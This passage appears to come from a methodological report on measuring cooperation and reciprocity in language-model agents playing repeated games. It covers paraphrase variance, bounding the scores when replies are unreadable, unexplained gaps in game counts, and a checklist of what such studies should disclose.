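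Running each paraphrase more times doesn't reduce the error that comes from variation between wordings. If the score varies across paraphrases with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over ten paraphrases has a standard error of about 3 points, however many times the experimenter runs each one. Ten paraphrases with 80 calls each are therefore much more useful than one paraphrase with 800 calls.

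### Unreadable replies and what to report

When their software couldn't read a model's reply, Han and colleagues asked again, and after three failures they recorded a defection. They point out that this can only lower a measured cooperation rate. But a false defection lowers a reciprocity index if the partner had just cooperated and raises it if the partner had just defected. In a repeated game, the partner may also retaliate for the false defection. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had no unreadable replies, but for the other models the released data don't show how many there were at each payoff size.

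It is better to treat unreadable replies as missing and calculate the score twice, counting them all as uncooperative and then all as cooperative. If 10 of 200 replies are unreadable and 150 of the rest are cooperative, the true rate lies between 75 percent (150 of 200) and 80 percent (160 of 200). If the conclusion holds at both ends of this range, the missing replies don't affect it.

Missing games also need checking. The frontier models in Affonso's study should all have played the same number of games, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 90 cooperation games and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 56. Under 1 percent of replies were unreadable, too few to explain the difference. If Gemini's missing games were mostly against cooperative partners, its reported cooperation rate is too low.

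A report on an agent's reciprocity should disclose:

- the exact model identifier, with its date, and when the calls took place. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's identifier has no date, so Google could replace the model behind it;
- every prompt in full, including system prompts, assigned personalities and translations;
- the sampling and reasoning settings, and how much history the agent saw;
- the number of calls or games planned, completed and unreadable in each condition;
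- the score under every wording and payoff size tried, with intervals, including the versions that didn't work;
- the raw replies.

Cost rarely justifies skipping these checks. Han and colleagues ran 2,000 games per model, which cost between $3.68 for GPT-5.4 Nano and $67 for Grok 4.20. The whole study, including pilots and failed runs, cost less than $160.
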